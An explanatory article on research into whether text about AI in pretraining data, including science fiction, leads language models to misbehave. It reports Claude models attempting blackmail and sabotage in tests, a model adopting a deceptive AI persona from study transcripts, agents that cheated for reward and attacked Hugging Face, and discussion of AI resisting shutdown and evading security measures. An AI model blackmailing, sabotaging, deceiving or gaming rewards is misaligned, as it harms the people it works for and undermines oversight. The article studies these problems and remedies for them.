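When engineers in a story tell a computer they are about to switch it off, the computer usually resists. A model can learn this pattern in pretraining because it helps predict such stories. Post-training then adds many examples of how an assistant behaves, but they can't cover every situation. One hypothesis is that when a situation is unlike any of these examples, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how "an AI" behaves.

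For this to happen, a model has to apply a description of some AI to itself, which models can do in simple cases. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "Latent AI makes Pangolin" and "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

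Something similar seems to have happened by accident with research transcripts rather than fiction. While training Claude 4, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from one of the company's studies, probably because transcripts from the study had ended up in the training data. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behavior.

Turner told Transformer that many of the failures seen in real models look suspiciously like ones people had predicted in blog posts and papers. The predictions may simply have been right, researchers may look only for the failures they expect, or the predictions may have helped cause the failures. He thought this last mechanism was probably real but called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical".

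It is also unclear how much of what models learn about AI comes from fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Most fiction, however, has no AI in it. Training data also includes a great deal of web text, where AI appears in news reports, research papers and arguments about its risks.

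### Models pretrained on different accounts of AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of the hypothesis. The researchers compared four small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), that were trained on different material about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in one model's extra documents and well in the other's. Other AI models wrote these documents in many forms, including news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries.

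The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. The extra documents covered only the scenarios from the articles and podcasts. Tice and colleagues held out the textbook questions to test whether the documents also affected answers about scenarios they didn't cover.

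The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad option. For the last column, the researchers post-trained the models and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
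| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples made by far the largest difference. They worked on the held-out questions too, and the improvement lasted through post-training.

The results for the bad examples are harder to interpret. When the researchers added them throughout training, the model made bad choices six percentage points more often on the article questions but no more often on the held-out ones. After post-training, this model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to target in post-training. But when the researchers added bad examples only near the end of training, the rate of bad choices rose on both sets of questions, and the increase remained after post-training.

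The model that saw bad examples throughout training was harmed less than the one that saw them only near the end, even though it saw the same late examples plus about ten times as many earlier. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They also couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, which cost about $35,000 each, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% looks more like guessing than a preference for that option. This model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position on the page. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so this tendency alone would pull its score toward 50% and may explain part of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models. However, guessing can't explain the 67%.

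A model could also get a low score without the good examples. OLMo 2, a publicly available model of about the same size, didn't have the extra documents and scored 8% when given the same instruction.

None of these comparisons isolates fiction, because the filter removed general discussion of AI along with characters such as HAL 9000, and the extra documents mixed fiction with other writing. A side experiment with two sets of fiction comes closest to testing stories alone. One set consisted of old novels and stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other was about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both worked much less well than the targeted documents.

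Tice and colleagues offer several possible reasons why stories about kind AI did so little good. The targeted documents closely resembled the test questions, while many of the words in stories go to plot and scenery. A small model may also be unable to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. Stories about bad AI might have a similarly small effect, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

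### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

The other main evidence comes from Anthropic's work on the 2025 blackmail tests. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail to Claude 4's safety training, which hardly covered tool use and so left the model to rely on its pretraining.

To check whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded the misbehavior, the researchers put a smaller model through a reduced version of that training. The smaller model's misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off, but it should have become more common if the training had rewarded it. The researchers add that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

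The renaming test is Kutasov and colleagues' most direct evidence that the model falls back on pretraining. In a scenario where an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. The researchers think that safety training had attached good behavior to the Claude character, so the model relied more on pretraining when it played someone else. But the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was named Claude. The test also can't show whether the model drew on fiction about AI or on other parts of pretraining, such as thrillers in which human characters blackmail their bosses.

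If pretraining had led the model to expect AI to behave badly, stories about AI behaving well might change that. The researchers had a model write openly fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training on these stories made misbehavior noticeably less common, though none of them was specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment that combined documents about the constitution with positive stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

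Kutasov and colleagues also tried about 12,000 stories whose characters show good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or keeping calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the focus on mental health mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have done as well.

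Stories thus seem to have helped Claude more than they helped the small models that Tice and colleagues trained. This may be because Anthropic's stories described the character's reasons for acting well, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

The stories' success is weak evidence about what caused the misbehavior, because other remedies worked as well or better. The researchers also trained Claude on conversations in which a user describes an ethical problem and gets thoughtful advice. These conversations aren't stories and contain no rogue AI, yet a fairly small set of them reduced misbehavior almost to zero. The fall from 65% to 19% also doesn't show how much the stories contributed, because that training also included the constitution documents.

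Anthropic is reporting on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the work exactly because they don't have its training data. The company also benefits from an explanation in which the problem started on the internet and Anthropic fixed it. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies might get different results and that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations.

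The perfect scores Anthropic reports for its newer models also need some qualification. Silicon Canals notes that Anthropic, in a footnote to its summary, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate below 1%, not at zero, and acknowledges that later models may have read about the test during pretraining. Such exposure doesn't affect the experiments with stories, because the researchers used models pretrained before Anthropic published the test.

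### What the headlines claimed

Accounts of the blackmail soon dropped the words "most likely". Anthropic itself said in a post on X that it believed the blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, described this text as "fictional stories". Ars Technica also referred to fiction in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The Next Web wrote that Claude did what was predicted in the stories, but added that this explanation might be incomplete.

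Anthropic's post on X was already more confident than its technical report, so journalists are only partly to blame. But their headlines mentioned only fiction, although "internet text" also includes news, essays and research papers. Journalists also changed some details. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* reported that a new name made Claude "a bit more likely" to attempt blackmail, but the published result is for sabotage, and Kutasov and colleagues describe the increase as significant.

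On October 3, 2026, Silicon Canals corrected an earlier article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause. The new version states that the research gives no factual basis for blaming novelists. The question of blame is awkward for Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had used their books without permission.

The press version combines several claims, and the evidence for them is of very different strength:

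| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety training had left a gap | Good. Better and more varied safety training greatly reduced the behavior. |
| The model filled the gap from pretraining | Fair. The renaming test and the effect of new documents both fit this. |
| It drew on text about AI in particular | Indirect. Tice and colleagues found that such text matters, but in much smaller models that answered multiple-choice questions. |
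| That text was mainly science fiction | Untested. None of the experiments removed only the fiction. |

To test the last claim, researchers would have to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data includes fiction about AI, give both the same safety training, and then run the blackmail scenario on each. The models would have to be larger than those of Tice and colleagues, which were too small to work as agents, so the experiment would be expensive.

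### Independent experiments in September 2026

Two newer studies by researchers outside Anthropic examine parts of the mechanism. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly training documents fix a model's later behavior. They gave models with up to 110 billion parameters the invented job of choosing which ship to send on a trading run. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

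Such examples leave the motive open, much as Claude's safety training included little about work with tools. The documents determined which motive each model learned. When the researchers introduced cases in which the charter and profit favored different ships, one model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and its counterpart chose the more profitable ship 92% of the time.

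The effect was also easy to destroy. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 practice examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favored profit, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Documents had much less influence when the models practiced by reinforcement learning instead of copying examples. In one such comparison, training on documents about the charter made a difference of only eight percentage points.

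If expectations learned from science fiction work the same way, they affect a model's behavior in situations that later training doesn't cover, and later training quickly overrides them elsewhere. The gap in Claude's safety training would then matter more than the stories that may have filled it.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. But their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged, while the ship examples favored neither motive. Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence isn't strong enough to justify relying on this kind of training for powerful systems. They add that AI companies may be using better methods than the ones the study could reconstruct.

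*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested the effect of stories directly, but with human characters. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful until insulted, then starts slipping in harmful suggestions. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations where the user turned rude.

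The model picked up odd habits from helpful characters more often than from dismissive ones, and from characters at elite universities more often than from those at less prestigious ones. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that the assistant takes more from characters who resemble it. If the effect holds for films, the polite and capable HAL would be a worse influence than the Terminator, though nobody has tested that. The effect also suggests that removing every story about AI from the training data wouldn't be enough to prevent bad behavior, because an assistant can also learn it from human characters.

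These experiments retrained finished assistants on small sets of very similar stories. In pretraining, a story is one of an enormous number of documents, so its influence could be far weaker.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a worry of Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that the problem may get far worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because people have written much more negatively about superhuman AI. The affinity effect lends some support to this worry, since such models would see themselves as more like HAL and Skynet.

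### Whether people should stop writing about dangerous AI

If text about rogue AI makes models worse, people who warn about AI might seem partly responsible for the danger, and some might decide to keep quiet. This concern was raised in a comment on Turner's post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control. He agreed with the hypothesis but asked for a prominent disclaimer, because he expected people to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who discusses the risks. Jenny Kitzinger had noticed supporters of other technologies using science fiction in much the same way.

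Turner at first thought a disclaimer would be too defensive. He replied that how much harm such writing does is an empirical question. If the effect is strong and developers do nothing about it, public discussion does some harm. He then added a notice headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". In it, he wrote that pessimists shouldn't stop sharing their opinions, and that their silence would make little difference among the trillions of words and word fragments in the training data.

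Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that it is hard to imagine a world in which the warnings were a mistake. If ordinary human text can't produce a misaligned AI, the warnings do no harm. If it can, developers need to know, and they can find out only if people discuss it. The warnings do damage only if human text is safe apart from them. Even then, *2001* already exists, so it is too late to keep such material out of the data.

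Randall treats text as either safe or unsafe, which is too simple. If the harm grows with the amount of text, another frightening essay could still do a little damage, and its author would have to weigh that against what readers learn from it.

The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that such fiction does little damage if developers also train models on good examples. Among models trained this way, filtering out other discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 9% to 4% before post-training and from 9% to 7% afterwards. Many of the good examples also describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so writing them requires first thinking about how an AI might go wrong.

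Others doubt that changing the text would help much. A science fiction writer commented on the Transformer article that AI behaves badly in stories for the same reason it would in reality. The writer argued that gaining power and avoiding shutdown are instrumental goals, so a capable system would arrive at them without learning them from fiction. Raemon, a commenter on Turner's post, made a similar point and added that an AI meant to help make stronger systems safe has to know how they can fail. Turner answered that he was concerned that training a model on "AI deceives" might make it more likely to deceive, and that he wasn't trying to keep AI ignorant of deception.

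Both mechanisms could operate at once, and neither explains everything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had learned to cheat because they were rewarded for it, and several gave up their own chances in order to help other agents, which HAL or Skynet would be unlikely to do. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that better stories would stop a model from cheating if its training rewards cheating.

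Most of the proposed remedies don't require writers to change what they write. Developers could filter out stories and essays about hostile AI, or keep them and label them as bad examples. They could also add stories about good AI. *AI 2027* suggests giving a model a million of them, and one organization received a $5,000 grant in 2025 to explore an "AI fiction publishing house". The students in Budapest who struggled to describe a good future with AI might find such stories hard to write, but Anthropic used a model to write the ones it needed.

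Alek Westover of Redwood Research would filter training data for a different reason. He wants to keep out descriptions of security measures, so that a misaligned model would have to work out how to get around them on its own and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. Researchers could still publish those descriptions for one another.
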